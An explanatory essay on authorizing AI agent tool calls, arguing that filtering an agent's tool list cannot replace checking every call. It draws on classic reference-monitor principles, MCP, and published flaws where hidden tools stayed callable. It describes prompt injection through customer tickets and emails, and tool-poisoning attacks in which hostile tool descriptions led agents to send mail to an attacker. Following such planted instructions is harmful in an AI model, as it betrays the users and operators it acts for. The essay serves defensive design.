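# Complete mediation for AI agent tool calls: is filtering the tool list enough, or must every call be checked?

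## Reference monitors and how an agent calls a tool

Complete mediation is the computer security principle that a system should check that every access to every object is authorized. Operating system designers wrote it down in the 1970s, for machines that many people shared. It has become a practical question again with AI agents, programs in which a language model selects the next action and ordinary software carries it out. An agent acts by calling tools. A tool is a named operation, such as sending an email or deleting a record, that the software runs when the model outputs a request for it.

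Many deployments limit an agent by giving it a list of tools that omits the ones it may not use. This is called discovery-time filtering. It takes little work to implement, and it is familiar from interfaces that hide a button from users who should not press it. But the filter runs before the agent requests anything, while complete mediation requires a check on every call. Filtering could replace those checks only if four conditions hold, all of which concern the whole system around the list.

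For example, a small online shop has a tool registry, the catalogue of tools in its deployment, that holds read_order, search_customers, refund_order, send_email, delete_customer and run_query. A support agent answers customers' tickets. It may read orders, refund up to 50 euros at a time and 200 euros a day, and send email only to the customer whose ticket is open. It has no right to use the other three tools, which are for the shop's managers and analysts.

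### Subjects, objects and authority

The vocabulary for describing such rules comes from a security problem at the United States Air Force. By 1972 it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but its existing defences worked mainly by keeping outsiders away from the machine. Keeping outsiders away does not stop a malicious user who has legitimate access to the system and can run programs on it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, argued that this kind of user was the serious threat.

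The report describes a computer system in terms of subjects and objects. A subject is an entity that can access resources, such as a user or a running program. An object is anything a subject can access, including data, programs, devices, memory, and other subjects. Anderson represents subjects' authority over objects as a matrix with a row for each subject and a column for each object. Each cell lists the subject's privileges over the object, such as READ or WRITE for a file and EXECUTE for a program. To enforce the matrix, a reference monitor checks each reference a program makes against those its user may make, and allows only the permitted ones.

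The support agent's row of the shop's matrix, turned on its side, looks like this:

| Tool | What it does | What the support agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| read_order | Returns the record of an order | Use it |
| refund_order | Pays money back to a customer | Up to 50 euros a time, 200 euros a day |
| send_email | Sends a message | Only to the customer whose ticket is open |
| search_customers | Finds customer records | Nothing |
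| delete_customer | Removes a customer record | Nothing |
| run_query | Runs a query on the shop's database | Nothing |

Four of the cells are yes or no. The other two depend on the amount, the refunds already made that day, and which ticket is open.

The object can be defined in more than one way. Since Anderson's objects include programs, refund_order can itself be an object, and the agent either has the right to execute it or does not. But the shop cares about the money and customer records behind the tools. If those are the objects, a single tool can reach many of them, and the right to use the tool leaves open which ones the agent may use it on.

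### The three requirements

Anderson sets three requirements for the mechanism. It must resist tampering, since a subject that can alter the monitor can grant itself any access. The system must always invoke it. And it must be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case. Under the second requirement, any group of programs that runs with validation suspended counts as part of the security apparatus, so those programs must also resist tampering and be small enough to verify.

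Real systems failed this test. The report's example is the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a form of reference monitoring. But to use an input or output device, a program had to go through the operating system's supervisor, most of which ran with the memory check suspended. Even if the memory check worked, then, the system did not always invoke it. If the supervisor is counted as the monitor, then the monitor and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely. Several penetration exercises against GCOS III had also succeeded, so it was not resistant to tampering either.

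Anderson also thought that a secure query system, in which users could only put questions to a database, was feasible even on the flawed machines of the day. Such a system narrows what users can reach, much like filtering an agent's tool list. But the report calls for both the narrow interface and a validation mechanism that properly checks all references to the database.

### Complete mediation and remembered checks

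*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for protection mechanisms. One is complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder call it the primary underpinning of a protection system. They apply it to initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running, and say it requires a foolproof way of identifying the source of every request.

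Saltzer and Schroeder also advise scepticism towards proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. If somebody's authority changes, the system must systematically update the results it has remembered.

A filtered tool list can be read as a remembered check. At some point, the shop's server worked out which tools the support agent may use and sent the result as a list. Relying on that list is compatible with the warning, but the designer must explain how it stays accurate when the agent's permissions change.

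Saltzer and Schroeder picture protection as an impenetrable wall around each object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. In their first worked example, the simplest case, the guard is a piece of hardware. A register holds the lowest memory address that a program may use and the number of locations beyond it, and circuitry in the path to memory compares every reference with those two values. The program cannot bypass the check, because there is no other path to memory, and it cannot rewrite the register, because only the supervisor program may load it. Checking every reference is practical here because the check is so small. A limit of 200 euros a day is more complicated to check, but a shop needs to check it far less often than a processor reads its memory.

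In the same paper, Saltzer and Schroeder exclude from their definition of protection any feature that is useful only for preventing mistakes. They thought it wrong to claim that the many commercial systems of 1975 with such features provided any security. A filtered list surely prevents mistakes, since a model that was never given the name delete_customer is unlikely to call it by accident. Protecting the customer records also requires the system to refuse the call if it arrives anyway.

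Least privilege, the principle that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, is separate from complete mediation. Shortening the tool list serves least privilege only if the agent also loses the privilege to use the removed tools. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in the security foundation's list of risks in language-model applications, also treats the two principles separately. It tells developers to offer an agent only the tools it needs. It separately tells them to enforce complete mediation, so that every request a tool makes to another system is checked there against a security policy, and to put authorization in those systems rather than let the model decide what it may do.

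Saltzer and Schroeder say, however, that their 1975 principles serve best as warnings rather than absolute rules. A design that violates one shows a sign of potential trouble, and its designer should make sure that the trouble is accounted for or unimportant. A developer who filters the tool list and never checks again therefore hasn't necessarily failed, but needs to explain why the missing checks are accounted for or unimportant.

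### From the list to the call

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard that lets agents list and call tools. Model Context Protocol (2026), which announced the version of 28 July 2026, reported close to half a billion downloads a month across its main software development kits. To illustrate how a tool call works, we follow a single ticket in which a customer tells the shop that a mug arrived broken and asks for 30 euros back.

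The harness is the program around the model that passes it the tool list and carries out the calls it proposes. Before the model can call a tool, the harness has to fetch the list by sending the shop's server a tools/list request. The server returns a definition of each tool, with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for the arguments. The specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), explicitly allows discovery-time filtering, in which the list varies with the authorization on the request, so a caller may receive only the tools its permissions cover. The support agent's list contains read_order, refund_order and send_email.

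The harness then gives the model these definitions, the shop's instructions and the text of the ticket. The model reads them and writes out a tool name (refund_order) and its arguments (the order number and 30 euros). No money has moved yet, because the model has only produced text in an agreed format. According to the developers' site AI Engineer, the model proposes an operation and its arguments, and application code performs the call after accepting the proposal.

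The harness's developer decides how it handles the proposal. The harness can refuse the call or ask a person to approve it. Under the specification, a human should always be in the loop and able to deny a call, but this is a recommendation, and many agents are useful precisely because nobody watches each step. If the harness goes ahead, it sends a second request, tools/call, containing the tool's name and arguments.

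That request may go straight to the server or through a gateway, a server between agents and tools that lists, routes and may check calls. Since the July version, requests over HTTP also carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can authorize a call by the tool's name without opening the message body. For the broken mug, the gateway would read refund_order in the header. The 30 euros would normally be in the body, unless the shop had marked the amount to be copied into a separate header.

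Finally, the tool runs and the refund goes through. The server returns a result, and the harness adds whatever text it contains to the model's input. The model then generates its next response from that input and may propose another call.

### Two requests with nothing between them

Listing tools and calling one are separate requests, and the protocol does not make a call depend on an earlier listing. The July version separated them further by abolishing the session, so each request is now independent and any copy of the server can answer it. The specification also forbids a server from varying the list by connection or as a side effect of other requests. A server that receives a tools/call therefore has no protocol-level record of which list the caller saw, or whether it requested one at all. AI Engineer points out that application code can call a known tool with no model involved.

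The filter therefore controls what the model reads. It limits what the server will do only if some component also checks each incoming call against the caller's authority. The Model Context Protocol specification says little about which component should do this, beyond requiring that servers "implement proper access controls". It gives more concrete guidance on handles, which are identifiers that a server issues so that one call can refer back to another, such as the ID of a shopping basket. For a server that authenticates its callers, the specification advises that "a handle is a name, not a capability", and that the server should validate the caller's authorization against the handle on every call. (A capability is an unforgeable reference that carries the right to use the thing it names.) This guidance covers only handles, but the same reasoning seems to apply to tool names, which are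 also ordinary strings that anyone can type.

In an April 2026 post, Microsoft made the complaint more bluntly, saying that MCP has no built-in point at which a policy decides whether a given agent may call a given tool with given arguments at a given time. Microsoft was introducing a toolkit that supplies such a point, so it had a reason to emphasize the gap, and its post predates the July version. The description still seems fair, because the standard requires servers to control access but lets their developers decide where and how.

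### Who is calling, and what they may do

A call-time check must establish who is making the request (authentication) and what that party may do (authorization), which are easy to confuse. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines authenticating as verifying the identity of a person or other external agent that makes a request, and authorizing as granting a principal access to certain information. A principal is the entity that holds the authorizations, so the system can hold it accountable.

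Suppose a call reaches the shop's server with a valid token belonging to the support agent. Verifying the token completes authentication, but the server must still refuse a refund of 80 euros because the agent isn't authorized to make it. Authorization depends on authentication, but not the reverse. If the server has the caller's identity wrong, it will apply the wrong row of the matrix. Anderson was explicit that the reference monitor presupposes positive identification of all users at all times and does not supply it.

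Checking an agent's calls is harder because the agent acts on somebody else's behalf. OWASP describes a common fault in which a tool meant to serve one user connects to other systems under a general account with high privileges. For example, a tool for reading the current user's documents might log in to the document store with an account that can open everybody's. The store correctly identifies the account and grants the access it is entitled to, so the check does not protect other users' documents. The fix is to pass the user's identity through to the last system and act there with only those of the user's rights that the task needs. In the shop example, if refund_order logs in to the payment provider as the shop itself, the provider has no reason to reject a refund of 500 euros, so an earlier component has to enforce the limit of 50.

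### The model as an untrusted caller

A shop can't simply trust its own agent, even though it chose the model and wrote the instructions, because the agent is exposed to prompt injection, in which the model reads text in data and follows it as an instruction. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) connects this with an old weakness of computers, which keep programs and data in the same memory, so that one can sometimes be mistaken for the other. Injection attacks on websites exploited a similar confusion. The distinction is even less clear in a language model, because text drives the model's reasoning.

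The support agent reads tickets written by strangers. A ticket can contain an instruction meant for the agent rather than the shop's staff, and the model may act on it. OWASP describes an assistant that summarizes a person's incoming mail. A malicious message leads the model to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The assistant only needed to read mail, but the developer had picked an extension that could also send it.

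Authentication doesn't prevent this, because the resulting call carries the agent's real credentials. The agent is much like Anderson's malicious user, except that it intends no harm and may have been reliable until it opened a malicious ticket. Damaging actions can also occur without an attacker. OWASP lists confabulation, caused by a poorly written prompt or a weak model, among their common triggers.

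It is hard to say how often prompt injection succeeds in the wild. OWASP (2026) describes the August 2026 edition of its list as drawing on thousands of real incidents. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running, but *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that a ranking based only on raw incidents would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP's explanation is that teams defend hard against injection, so few clean cases reach a public database. That may well be right, though the count would also be low if practitioners were overrating the threat. The design advice does not depend on the count. OWASP recommends assuming that somebody will eventually get past the model's instructions, and limiting what the model can do and what its outputs can reach.

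An alternative is to put the rules in the prompt and rely on the model to follow them. Microsoft tested this internally with 45 adversarial and 15 legitimate prompts, using only safety instructions in the prompt to restrain the agent. It reports a policy violation rate of 26.67% and describes this as more than one in four adversarial scenarios succeeding, which would be 12 of the 45. The test is small, and Microsoft ran it in the course of presenting its own product. Another model or set of prompts would no doubt give a different rate. But an attacker who fails can usually write a second ticket, so even a far lower rate would be poor for a control meant to enforce a refund limit.

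Anderson's requirements give a reason to expect this, independent of any one test. If the model is treated as a reference monitor, anyone whose text it reads can tamper with it. It is also too large to analyze completely, and Anderson already thought 200,000 instructions were too many. The system doesn't always invoke it either, because other code can call the tools directly. Better models will presumably follow injected instructions less often, which is useful, but all three problems will largely remain.

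The check therefore has to sit outside the model. Google's Android Developers guide for app developers, *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, recommends that the services behind a function that a model can trigger authenticate, authorize and validate each request themselves. Zhang and colleagues insist on a check at every attempt, not only the first. Their proposed framework, AgentSandbox, uses fixed rules to check every message between a working agent and the outside world, even though other parts of the system adjust their policies as they learn.

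The shop's server can use a valid token to determine which agent sent the call to refund_order, but not whether the shop's instructions or a sentence in the customer's ticket prompted it.

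## What filtering the tool list does, and when it would be enough

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenPort Protocol*, give an exact definition of discovery-time filtering. OpenPort is a specification for a gateway between agents and an application. Each tool declares the scopes it requires, where a scope is a fixed label for one kind of access, such as reading transactions. An administrator grants a set of scopes to each integration, meaning each agent program that connects. The tools visible to an integration *a* are then:

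VisibleTools(a) = { t ∈ T : ReqScopes(t) ⊆ Scopes(a) and PolicyAllows(a, t) }

T is the whole tool registry. The first condition holds if the integration has every scope that the tool *t* requires, so a tool that requires two scopes stays hidden from a caller with only one of them. PolicyAllows covers any other reason for hiding a tool, such as an administrator having disabled it. Both conditions depend on the caller's current authority, so two callers can receive different lists, and one caller's list can change from day to day.

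Suppose that in the shop, read_order requires the scope orders.read, refund_order requires orders.read and refunds.create, and send_email requires mail.send. The other three tools require customers.read, customers.delete and database.query. The support agent holds only the first three scopes, so three of the six tools remain on its list. If the shop suspends refunds for a week, PolicyAllows becomes false for refund_order and the list shrinks to two.

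The formula can only show or hide each tool, so it cannot express the limit of 50 euros. The shop could still state the limit in the list, for instance by setting a maximum amount in the tool's argument schema, and a model that reads it will usually comply.

Commercial products already filter the tool list. According to Okta's *Scope-based tool loading*, the identity company's MCP server reads the scopes in a caller's access token and silently removes every tool whose scope is missing. The server also enforces the scopes when a tool runs.

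### Fewer tools to choose from

A shorter list can help even when nobody is attacking the agent. In *ToolChoiceConfusion*, Babu and Iyer (2026) gave four models 102 simulated tasks involving calendars, email and files. With all 100 tools visible, the models completed 83% of the tasks and chose a wrong tool 1.25 times per task. When a filter showed them only the tool needed next, they completed 99% and chose a wrong tool 0.01 times per task. They also processed about a tenth as much text, 2,405 tokens per task instead of 24,569.

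That filter had much more information than a permission filter has. Babu and Iyer recorded what each tool needs and what it produces, and gave the filter the goal of each task, so it could search for the shortest route to that goal. A server that filters by scope has no information about the task. Cruder filters in the same experiment did worse than no filter. Showing only the five tools whose wording best matched the task cut success to 61%, presumably because the right tool was often missing. A permission filter avoids that problem, since any tool it correctly hides would have been useless to the agent.

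The gain also depends on the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku went from 48% to 94%, but Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task even with 100 tools listed. Both models are well behind current ones, so the accuracy gain is probably smaller now.

The benefit of filtering probably also depends on how long the list was to begin with. *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark for scientific agents, compared a catalogue of 170 tools with a basic set of six. Agents with the full catalogue scored 9.80 points lower and used 19% more tokens, although scores did not fall steadily as the catalogue grew. *SPRING-5* (2026) found that the baseline cost of agents' work was about the same with one, five or ten tools on offer. Filtering cuts the shop's list from six tools to three, so it probably won't improve accuracy or cost much.

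Filtering the tool list may still reduce unnecessary calls. In *OverAct*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in eight settings, such as banking and healthcare, with six tools in each. All seven models called more tools than the requests needed, by about 0.7 calls per request on average. For example, an agent asked only for an account balance might also fetch the transaction history. The excess grew with the number of tools available, though more slowly than the number of tools. The benchmark is strict because it counts any call that the user's literal words do not require, and some users would welcome the extra information. But extra calls expose private data, and a support agent without search_customers is less likely to look up a customer's other records just to be thorough.

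Tool definitions also take up room in the model's input. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites guidance from Anthropic in which 58 tools used about 55,000 tokens before the agent had read any request. Some installations exceeded 134,000 tokens.

### Names that outsiders do not see

Zhu and colleagues also want filtering to keep tools secret. They assume an attacker may be able to see whatever the agent sees, including tool descriptions and error messages. If the support agent's list contained delete_customer and run_query, a customer who got the agent to repeat its list would learn that the shop's server offers both. The software company Progress gives the same reason in *Scope gating for discovery and execution*, part of its documentation, where it says filtering makes the catalogue harder to enumerate.

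The benefit seems real but small, because most tool names are easy to guess and others appear in public documentation. Under open design, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles, a protection mechanism should not depend on attackers' ignorance of how it works. Error messages can also reveal hidden tools. OpenPort has separate error codes for a missing scope and an unknown action, so a caller who guesses a name could learn from the refusal whether the tool exists, unless the server returns the same code in both cases.

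### Descriptions that act before any call

The strongest security argument for filtering is that a tool's description can itself carry an attack. *Jumping the line*, an April 2025 post by the security firm Trail of Bits, gave an early explanation of the problem. The model reads every description on the list as ordinary text, so a hostile server can write an instruction into one, and the model may follow it while using other tools. Because the hostile tool never has to run, checking calls to it would not catch the attack.

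Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) named this attack tool poisoning and demonstrated it on Cursor, a coding agent. The researchers connected the agent to a trusted server that could send email and to a hostile one whose only tool added numbers. That tool's description contained hidden instructions about email. The agent then used the trusted server's email tool to send every message to the attacker's address, even when the user had named a different recipient.

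A call-time check on the recipient would have blocked this message, because the shop's agent may write only to the customer whose ticket is open. But such a check can catch only forbidden calls. Trail of Bits gives the example of a tool description that leads a model to suggest code with security weaknesses, which may involve no tool call at all. In the shop, a poisoned description might lead the agent to grant undeserved 49-euro refunds or give customers false information in its replies.

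The success rate of such attacks depends heavily on the model. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, ran 45 attack scenarios against 18 models in 12 frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build harnesses. The tools really ran, and 22.9% of the attacks succeeded. Most of these successes consisted of the agent sending a call the attacker wanted. The researchers confirmed the theft of a secret in 12.1% of the successful attacks, or under 3% of all runs. Success rates ranged from 0.4% against Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% against Amazon Nova Pro. In nine of the frameworks the rate was between 23% and 26%, and none of the 12 contained a deliberate defence.

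The result for Claude Fable 5 shows that more capable models need not be easier to exploit. They often were in earlier tests with MCPTox, a benchmark of 1,348 malicious cases built on 45 real servers, according to *Weighing the Envelope* (2026). But models don't always refuse the attacks they recognize. Shaikh and Montaruli saw Claude Sonnet 5 identify a poisoned description as a prompt injection and then make the call anyway.

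Leaving a tool off the list keeps its description out of the model's input, which a check at call time can't do. But OpenPort's formula tests the caller's scopes, and a poisoned tool may well be one the caller is entitled to use, so the formula could let it through. A hostile server writes its own list, so the filter has to sit in the harness or a gateway, and somebody has to decide which servers' tools may reach the model.

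Automatic screening of the text can only partly replace that decision. Shaikh and Montaruli tried a scanner that looks for suspicious patterns, and it rejected 20 of their 45 scenarios and 7.2% of a set of harmless descriptions. A one-time review is not enough either, because a server can change a description after the user has approved it. Invariant Labs recommends storing a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved description and checking the current text against it before the tool runs.

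### Being visible and being callable

None of these benefits depends on using the list to decide which calls may run. *OpenAgenet* (Xu, 2026), a design for a directory in which agents from different organizations can find one another's services, separates finding a service from being allowed to call it. A service is discoverable once a directory node has validated it and shows it in search results, but it is callable only if it accepts the caller's identity and its own business rules allow the request. Xu writes that public visibility, discoverability and authorization to invoke "cannot be collapsed into one Boolean value", and leaves the final decision on a call to the service.

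OpenAgenet has little choice, because the operator of an open directory doesn't know the internal rules of every service in it. The shop, by contrast, writes both the list and the rules, so it could try to make them agree. Xu's distinction shows that visibility and permission are separate questions, but a single organization might still be able to show an agent exactly the tools it is permitted to use.

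MCP's users have disagreed about how closely the tool list should match the user's permissions. In the GitHub discussion *Can tools/list surface scope requirements to reduce runtime 403s?*, the contributor who opened it described a model with 150 tools in its context, only 40 of which the user could use. (403 is the HTTP status code for a forbidden request.) The other 110 use up tokens and make the model more likely to attempt calls that the server will refuse. The contributor asked whether servers should filter the list for each user, and whether the list could state which scopes each tool requires.

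The only respondent favoured stating the scopes but opposed full filtering by default. An agent that sees a tool it can't yet use can plan to request the missing permission, and an operator can more easily work out why a call failed. In the respondent's proposal, the list serves only as a hint, and the server decides whether to allow each call when it is made, based on the current token, user, resource and environment. This gives up some of the benefits above, since the model would still read the descriptions of tools it can't use.

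The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets each server choose whether its tool list varies by user. Under MCP's *TTL for list results*, a server must mark each list for caching as either public, which suits a list that is the same for everyone, or private, which suits one that varies by user. MCP's *Sessionless MCP*, a related proposal, argued that a list should depend only on the server's deployment and the authenticated caller, because clients could then store it and share it with their subagents.

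An MCP list can therefore reflect who is asking, but not what the agent has done so far or is about to do. A filter like Babu and Iyer's, which changes at every step of a task, would have to run in the harness. This limit also matters for security, because some permissions depend on the agent's earlier actions or its next one.

### The argument that filtering is enough

Suppose the shop writes its entire policy as a predicate, a function whose value is either true or false:

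May(c, t, x, h, τ)

May is true if the caller *c* may call the tool *t* with the arguments *x*, after the earlier calls *h*, at the time *τ*. For the support agent, it is true for a first refund of 30 euros in the morning and false for a refund of 80 euros. It is also false for a refund of 30 euros if the agent has already refunded 180 that day, because the total would exceed 200. A system with call-time checks computes May for every call and runs the tool only if the result is true.

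A system that relies on filtering alone computes something simpler. At an earlier time *s*, it decides which tools to put on the caller's list. After that it runs whatever calls the caller is able to make. The case for treating this as equivalent to checking every call needs four premises:

The first premise is that the agent can invoke only listed tools, meaning that if a call to *t* runs, *t* was on the list the caller received at time *s*.

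Premise 2: Permission does not change between the list and the call. The caller is allowed to use *t* at time *τ* if and only if it was allowed to use *t* at time *s*.

Premise 3 is that, for a given caller and time, permission depends only on the tool. May then has the same value whatever the arguments *x* and the history *h*, so we can write it as May(c, t, τ).

Premise 4: Every effect passes through listed tools. The agent has no other way to read or change anything that the policy protects.

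Conclusion: Filtering the list allows and prevents exactly the same things as checking every call.

To see that the conclusion follows, assume that the server worked out the list correctly, so that *t* is on it exactly when May(c, t, s) is true. (A call-time check also has to compute its rule correctly, so this assumption favours neither design.) Now take any call to *t* at time *τ*. By premise 1, the call can run only if *t* is on the list, and if *t* is on the list then nothing stops it, because this system has no later check. So:

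the call runs ⇔ t is on the list ⇔ May(c, t, s) ⇔ May(c, t, τ) ⇔ May(c, t, x, h, τ)

The second step uses the correctness of the list, the third uses premise 2, and the last uses premise 3. The final expression is what a call-time check would compute, so the two systems make the same decision on every call. Premise 4 extends the result from tool calls to everything the agent can affect.

The argument is valid, so anybody who thinks that filtering falls short has to reject at least one premise. Each premise can fail in the shop:

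| Premise | How it could fail in the shop |
|---|---|
| 1. Only listed tools can be invoked | A program sends the server a call to delete_customer, which was not on its list, and the server runs it |
| 2. Permission does not change | The shop withdraws the agent's right to make refunds while the agent is working through the morning's tickets |
| 3. Permission depends on the tool alone | The agent requests a refund of 80 euros |
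| 4. Every effect passes through listed tools | The agent can also run scripts on a machine that stores the database password |

### What the premises ask for

For security, the shop needs only the half of premise 2 that rules out the agent losing a permission after it receives its list. If the agent gains a permission, the filter is too strict until the next list arrives, which is a nuisance but lets nothing forbidden through.

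MCP does not make premise 1 true, since a server can receive a call from a program that never requested a list. A published flaw in a server for managing Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines, was of this kind. The obvious way to make the premise true is for some component to look up the tool name in every incoming call and refuse any name that isn't on the caller's list, but that is itself a call-time check. It is not much more complicated than the hardware comparison in Saltzer and Schroeder's first example, but it has to happen on every call, and the caller must have no way around it. So in most systems filtering can't replace call-time checks altogether. At best it reduces them to a simple comparison of names, because the harder decisions were made when the list was filtered.

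One way to avoid even the lookup is to make it impossible for the caller to express an unlisted call. A harness could restrict the model's output so that its calls can name only listed tools. This would make premise 1 true of the model, but it wouldn't restrict other programs that can reach the server, so the harness would also have to be the only route to the tools.

Unlike the other three premises, premise 4 is one that a call-time check at the tool interface also depends on. If the agent can reach the customer database through a script, a filter and a check on tool calls will both miss that access. The two systems would still allow and block the same tool calls, but neither would provide complete mediation.

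Premise 3 is the one the shop's policy plainly contradicts. Of the three tools on the support agent's list, only read_order is permitted unconditionally. The shop could try to satisfy the premise by replacing refund_order with a tool whose code never pays out more than 50 euros. Permission to use that tool would no longer depend on the amount, but only because the tool itself would check the amount on every call. The daily limit would still be a problem.

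OpenPort's designers do not rely on premise 3 either. Alongside the formula for visible tools, Zhu and colleagues define a second predicate that the gateway must evaluate for each request. It is true only if all six of its parts are true:

- The credential is valid.
- The network address is acceptable.
- The caller is within its rate limit.
- The caller holds the scopes that the tool requires.
- The policy allows this tool with these arguments.
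- The data belongs to the caller's own organization or workspace.

The scope check is the only one that depends just on the caller and the tool. The rate limit depends on history, since the reference version of the gateway accepts up to 240 requests a minute from each combination of key and address. The policy can depend on the arguments, for example by limiting how many days of records one query may cover. A perfectly accurate tool list would therefore settle the scope check but leave most of the other checks undecided.

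All four premises can hold in a simple system. Suppose the shop has a second agent that writes a sales summary each morning. Its one tool takes no arguments and returns the previous day's total. The harness starts afresh for each summary, contains only that tool's code, and finishes within a minute. Nothing else can reach the sales figures through it, and the shop accepts that permission changes take effect the next day. Filtering the list is enough here, and a separate check on the call would change no decision. If the shop then adds a date argument to the tool and wants the agent to see only the current quarter, premise 3 fails and the server has to check the call.

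## Hidden tools that can still be called

Premise 1 is that an agent can invoke only the tools on its list. The premise fails if the software that receives the agent's calls runs a call to a tool that isn't on that list.

### How a name arrives without the list

The shop's support agent has a tool list that omits delete_customer, but the name can still reach the model in several ways. The simplest is through documentation. Many tool servers are open-source projects whose public READMEs list their tools, and the model may have read those READMEs in training. The security company NeuralTrust makes this point about a server for managing Kubernetes, whose README lists the tools that operators might want to restrict.

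The model can also get a hidden tool's name from an earlier session. If the shop took search_customers away from the agent last week, the name may remain in a saved conversation that the harness feeds back to the model. A survey, *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), describes agents that confidently call outdated tools because they have not adapted to a change in the available tools. A customer may also mention the name in a ticket, or an attacker may put it there as part of a prompt injection.

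A model can also guess the name of a hidden tool. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) counts calls to nonexistent tools as a form of hallucination. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) tested for this by asking models to use a particular tool while offering them only an unrelated one, and reported that strengthening a model's reasoning made such hallucinations more common. Current models may behave differently. A call to an invented tool usually fails harmlessly because the tool doesn't exist. But a tool hidden by a filter does exist, and an agent that can see read_order and refund_order might well guess delete_customer.

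In a nested call, a permitted tool calls another tool on the agent's behalf. The model may never write the second tool's name, because the name can be in the first tool's code.

Filtering also hides the argument schema, but this makes it only slightly harder for a caller to supply arguments in the right format. The documentation usually describes the arguments too, and delete_customer probably needs only a customer number.

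### Three published flaws

NeuralTrust discusses mcp-server-kubernetes, a server that lets agents manage clusters, the groups of machines on which an organization runs its software. An operator could use any of three settings to restrict the server to read-only tools, non-destructive tools, or tools on a list the operator wrote. The project documented all three as access controls. The code that answered tools/list applied them, but the code that answered tools/call ran whichever tool the request named without checking these settings.

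Fluid Attacks' *Authentication mechanism absence or evasion In mcp-server-kubernetes* credits the discovery to Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security. In tests on a live cluster, all three settings removed the tool for deleting resources from the list, but the tool still ran when called. The server could also require an access token, but the token only controlled who could connect. A client restricted to a single read-only tool could still delete resources if it had a valid token. The possible damage depended on the permissions of the account the server ran under. In development environments, that account often had full control of the cluster, which gave the same control to any client that could reach the server.

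NVD's *CVE-2026-46519 Detail* (2026), the entry in the United States government's vulnerability database, describes the access control as "effectively cosmetic". OSV's *CVE-2026-46519* (2026), from an open database of software flaws, rates the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10 and lists all releases before 3.6.0 as affected. Version 3.6.0 fixed it by also applying the operators' existing filter rules at the start of the code for tools/call, which now returns an error for any tool outside the allowed set.

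Obot, a platform that gives an organization's staff access to many MCP servers through one gateway, had a similar flaw, but it exposed whole servers. Administrators write rules that determine which groups may use which server. GitHub's *Obot has an authorization bypass in /mcp-connect/{id}* (2026) explains that any logged-in user who had a server's identifier could connect to that server and call its tools, whatever the rules. The interface correctly left the server out of the menus of users who weren't allowed to use it, and Obot's login process correctly determined that they weren't authorized. But a second check, which belonged to the user interface, wrongly granted access, and that was apparently enough to let them connect.

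GitHub's example is a personnel system that an administrator has opened to only two employees. Obot connected to such systems with credentials stored for the platform, so an outsider's calls could reach anything those credentials could, which might include tools for changing employee records. The identifier in effect worked as a password, although it was not designed as one. GitLab's *GHSA-vw82-7fv8-r6gp* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 9.6. Obot fixed it in version 0.21.1.

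The third flaw was in the filter itself. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, assembled an agent's tools in two stages. It first removed the core tools that the operator's policy denied. It then added tools from bundled MCP servers and language servers (programs that analyse code for an editor) without applying the policy to them. A tool that the operator had explicitly denied could therefore remain available to the agent.

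According to OSV's *GHSA-qrp5-gfw2-gxv4* (2026), this was a local bypass and did not let outsiders take over the gateway. It worked only if an operator had set up both a bundled source of tools and a policy that should have restricted it. The severity score is 5.2 in GitLab's *GHSA-qrp5-gfw2-gxv4* (2026), 4.8 in OSV's advisory, and 2.3 in VulnCheck's *OpenClaw &lt; 2026.4.20*. Version 2026.4.20 applies the policy to the bundled tools before adding them.

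OpenClaw violated the assumption that the system works out the tool list correctly. It did not violate premise 1, since the agent could call only the tools in its set. The repaired version still relies on a filter, which works as long as developers remember to pass each new source of tools through it. A policy check when each call is made would not depend on how the tool was added to the set.

A fix can also miss one of the paths to a tool. Open WebUI, a chat interface that organizations host themselves, lets administrators mark a tool server as private. Corgea's *Open WebUI's chat completion API allows tool restrictions to be bypassed* reports that users could still name a private tool in a request, and the software would run it with the server's own stored token. Version 0.7.0 added a permission check for tools stored locally, but MCP servers used a different code path, and users could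 still reach private ones until version 0.8.6.

### Hidden links on the web

Web developers have known about this problem for decades. A site may show the link to its administration page only to administrators but still serve the page to anyone who types its address. Requesting such a page directly is called forced browsing. The usual fix is to check the user's permissions on every request for the page. Hiding the link is still worthwhile, but only to keep the menu tidy.

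The vulnerability databases classify the agent flaws in the same categories as ordinary web flaws, taken from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard catalogue of software faults. The Kubernetes flaw appears under CWE-863, incorrect authorization. GitLab lists OpenClaw's flaw under CWE-862, missing authorization, and Obot's under CWE-284, improper access control. The choice between these categories is somewhat arbitrary. VulnCheck puts OpenClaw's flaw under incorrect authorization, and the Kubernetes server arguably had no authorization on the call at all.

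The comparison with websites probably understates the problem for agents. People rarely type the address of a hidden administration page by accident, so most visitors never discover that it is open. But a model may call a hidden tool after guessing its name or reading it in a ticket, using genuine credentials.

### The confused deputy

A server that checks every call can still run a tool the agent is forbidden to use if the call comes from a caller with more authority than the agent. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes this problem through a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

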